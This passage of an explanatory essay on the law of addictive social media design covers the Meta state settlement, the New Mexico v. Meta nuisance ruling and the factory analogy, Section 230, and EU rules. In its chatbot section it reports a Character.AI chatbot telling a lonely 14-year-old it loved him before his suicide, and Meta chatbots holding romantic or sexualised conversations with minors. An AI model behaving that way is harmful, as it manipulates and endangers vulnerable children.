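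Meta could agree in a settlement to limits that a court might have had no power to impose, so the settlement is weak evidence of what a court could order if a company refused to agree.

Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue despite the settlement, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal school-district case in May. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the companies, expected the next such case to reach trial in January 2027.

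### New Mexico's factory

New Mexico sued Meta on its own, and its case is the most useful test of the line between design and speech because the judge gave detailed reasons for what he would and wouldn't order. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains in *State of New Mexico v. Meta* that the state deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. That part of the case was about whether Meta had misled people about its platforms' risks, and a company can be liable for misleading people however its feed is designed.

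In the second part, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered, without a jury, whether the platforms were a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as the right to fish in a public river. On 6 August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund. Meta will appeal (Lohmann, 2026, *New Mexico Attorney General lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*).

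Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory whose smoke was making a town ill. They argued that a judge could order the owner to stop the smoke and repair the damage, but could not close the factory, obstruct production or make the owner pay for unrelated illnesses. Judge Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. In the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, he treats Meta's platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

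The comparison works well for people who don't use the apps. Meta objected that its services are private, but the judge found that their effects spread, as smoke does. Teachers lose class time to pupils' phones, and hospitals run out of beds for children in crisis. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* compares the fund to money for an environmental clean-up.

It also explains why Meta couldn't defend itself by pointing to TikTok and YouTube. A court can order one factory to clean up even if another pollutes just as much. On the counterfactual account of harm, neither of Leo's two apps harmed him, because he would have used the other one instead. Biedscheid found that Meta was a substantial factor in the harm, then reduced the payment to reflect its market share.

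The comparison is less helpful for harm to the users themselves. A shoe factory's owner can filter the smoke without changing the shoes, but Instagram's users encounter the supposed pollution while they are using the product. Psychological harm corresponds to the townspeople's asthma rather than the smoke, so the analogy leaves open what the platform emits that causes it. The case depends on that cause, because Meta has a strong defence under Section 230 if it is dieting videos and a much weaker one if it is notifications at two in the morning.

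A factory owner gains nothing from smoke, and could filter it and still sell as many shoes. Asking Meta to reduce compulsive use is more like asking the factory to make fewer shoes, because Meta sells advertisers access to people's attention and may lose money if people stop scrolling sooner. An internal presentation from 2020, which the judge cites, connected fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.

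The judge's remedy doesn't follow the analogy closely either. The state had asked for $3.7 billion. According to a news report carried by techyes, Meta's lawyer replied that a court could make the company pay "to build the filter on the smokestack" but not to build hospitals for people who breathe the air. Biedscheid refused to fund new buildings and cut the state's proposed fifteen years to five. But $420 million of the $567 million he ordered Meta to pay, or 74 per cent, is for treatment, and he left most of the design unchanged, including autoplay and content recommendation.

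The judge accepted an expert's estimate that 21 per cent of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts denied that research has established causation. Even if the estimate is right, it covers all the effects of social media, including those of other users' posts. Biedscheid rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state was suing over design and not content, so an appeal court could reasonably ask how much of the 21 per cent is due to design, which apparently nobody has measured.

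### What the judge changed

Biedscheid found that autoplay, endless scrolling, like counts and notifications together make a product that many teenagers find very hard to stop using. He then separated the features by how closely each is tied to the way users see content.

| Feature | Link to content, in the judge's view | Order for New Mexico users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | Weak | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours, except messages from connections and urgent alerts |
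| Like counts | Weak | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Autoplay and endless scrolling | Close | No change |
| Recommendation of content | Close | No change |
| Total time | Not discussed | No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |

He thought changing autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendations might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because these features determine how people see other people's posts. He was also reluctant to restrict Meta alone when its competitors use the same features, and thought legislatures should make rules for the whole industry. He called the state's proposals for the algorithms "vague and aspirational".

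In practice he did restrict one kind of recommendation, barring Meta from suggesting a New Mexico child's account to an adult who isn't already connected to the child. An internal test from 2019 had found that teenagers made up 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". This is a strong case for treating design separately from speech, because the danger comes from the introduction and would exist even if everything the child had posted was harmless.

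In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026), who testified for the state, points out a tension in the ruling. Biedscheid holds that Section 230 doesn't apply when he decides whether Meta is liable, because the case is about design, but he cites Section 230 as a reason to leave some of the same design alone in deciding what Meta must change.

The two rulings are partly compatible. A court can require a company to warn people about a danger without making it redesign the product, and Biedscheid ordered many warnings, including a daily information screen for users under 18 during their first 30 days. Meta can show those screens without altering any posts. But the fund pays for treating harms that he attributes partly to autoplay. If ordering Meta to switch off autoplay would treat it as a publisher, it is hard to see why ordering it to pay for autoplay's effects would not.

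The judge's division also has little to do with how much speech each measure restricts. A teenager who has used up their 90 hours can't read or post anything on either app until the next month, but with autoplay off they could still watch every video by tapping on it. The cap will affect only heavy users, since it allows about three hours a day. Lubin reports that the most active 1 per cent of New Mexico teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on the two apps, so the cap would cut their use by at least about 30 per cent. He thinks courts should focus on such users, because an average across all teenagers hides how badly some are affected.

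Federal judges in California have separated design from speech in almost the opposite way. In September 2025 an appeals court let most of the state's restrictions on algorithmic feeds for children stand, but blocked a rule that hid like counts by default. On 5 August 2026, the day before Biedscheid's order, a federal judge there ruled that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech, according to PPC Land. Like counts are arguably speech, because readers learn from them what other people think of a post, whereas they learn much less from a notification that someone has posted.

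### Autoplay with nothing to watch

Some critics deny that courts can separate design from content. They argue that nobody would stay up until three in the morning watching an app that autoplayed blank screens. People stay for the videos, so a complaint about autoplay is really a complaint about videos. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, warns that if officials can persuade judges and juries that their real target is product design, "all bets are off" for the protection of online speech. Meta made a similar argument in Los Angeles when it said the plaintiff was addicted to content.

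Autoplay may play a part in harm even though it harms nobody without something to watch. A loudspeaker disturbs nobody until someone plays music through it, yet a city can still limit the volume. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the US Supreme Court allowed New York to make performers at a Central Park bandstand use the city's sound equipment and technician. The rule was about noise and applied regardless of what the performers had to say. Similarly, courts can hold a company liable for how it delivers videos, provided the liability doesn't depend on what the videos show.

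A useful test is whether the company could do what the law requires without removing, checking or reordering any posts. Snap could have dropped its speed filter and kept every photo. Meta could turn off autoplay and leave every video where it was. By this test, autoplay belongs with notifications, and Biedscheid was too cautious about Section 230. Endless scrolling also belongs with notifications, since a "next page" button would lead to the same posts. Ranking fails the test, because a court can't order a new ranking without changing which posts people are likely to see.

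The test also protects books. A thriller may keep people up as late as a feed does, but its author would have to rewrite the chapters to remove the cliffhangers. A streaming company, by contrast, can turn off autoplay without changing the episodes.

*Lemmon* doesn't settle whether courts will accept this reasoning, because the danger in that case came from driving too fast, not from watching anything. In a closer case in 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that TikTok had knowingly used addictive features to keep young people on the app. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 did not shield Meta from the state's design claims either. But these decisions only let the claims go forward, and a plaintiff still has to prove that the features caused an injury.

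The critics' argument is strongest here. Jurors in an addiction case may hear about both autoplay and upsetting videos, and they can't run an experiment to separate the effects. If design and content worsen each other's effects, as in the invented two-by-two trial, there may be no single correct way to divide the harm between them. A judge can tell jurors to ignore the content, but it is hard to know whether they have.

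### When the product writes the words

Chatbots make the distinction harder to apply, because a company can't say that another user wrote the harmful message. Section 230 covers information from "another" provider, so it probably doesn't protect a company from claims about what its own chatbot writes. How the First Amendment applies is less clear, because a chatbot can produce a sentence that no person decided to say, unlike the book whose ideas were protected in *Winter*.

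In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots made by Character.AI. The judge wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, but not about ideas or expressions in the conversations. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

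Her distinction works for some complaints. If an app fails to check users' ages, the company can add a check without changing how the chatbot talks. But if the complaint is that the chatbot told a lonely boy it loved him, the company has to fix that by making the chatbot say something else, so changing the design also changes the words.

Biedscheid's order includes a rule of this second kind. Meta must prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and must stop adults from using them to simulate such conversations with children. He noted that Meta, after spending much of the trial explaining how teenagers get round its safety tools, expressed "exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He was right that the misuse was foreseeable. But unlike switching off autoplay, the rule restricts conversations by subject, and this part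 of his order does not discuss the First Amendment. Protecting children from sexual conversations is a much better reason for restricting content than most, but an appeal court may still want a First Amendment justification.

A rule about time spent would be easier to defend as a rule about design. Lubin expects that people who spend as many hours a week talking to chatbots as they would at a full-time job will need extra protection. A company could interrupt these users after a few hours, whatever they were talking about.

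### Europe's rules on addictive design

Section 230 and the First Amendment don't apply to European regulators' cases. EU law also protects freedom of expression, but it allows proportionate limits on it. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce serious risks to users' well-being, whether those risks come from posts or from the design of the service.

According to PPC Land, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on 10 July 2026 that Instagram and Facebook breach the Act through addictive design. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender systems. Of these, Biedscheid restricted only notifications and the recommendation of children's accounts. Meta can contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be about $12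 billion, roughly the minimum Meta agreed to pay the American states.

To fine Meta under these rules, the Commission has to show that the company failed to deal with a risk, which is easier than showing that autoplay made a particular teenager ill. A risk-based rule makes sense when researchers can't yet say how much of the harm comes from each feature. But a fine doesn't compensate a teenager who did become ill.

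The Commission also wants more specific rules. On 11 November 2026 it proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace a directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not taken positions on it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find many valuable ideas in it but question its scope and coherence, and how much protection it will give.

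An EU regulation would apply to every company that offers these services in Europe. This would resolve Biedscheid's worry about restricting one company but not its rivals, and it is the kind of rule he thought a legislature should make.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission estimates its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. By counting lost time, the Commission can make a case against addictive features without proving that they damage anyone's ability to concentrate or cause a distinct kind of harm. But the estimate covers the whole package, including rules on other manipulative practices, so it doesn't show how much people lose to endless feeds.

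The proposal would give users an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the Commission still leaves too much of the work to users. The American experiment with time limits gives some support to both sides. Most participants chose to restrict their own use, so many people would probably use an off switch if they knew about it. But researchers told the participants about the tool for setting limits. A user who opens an app with autoplay already running has to find the switch first, and would be better off if autoplay were off by default.
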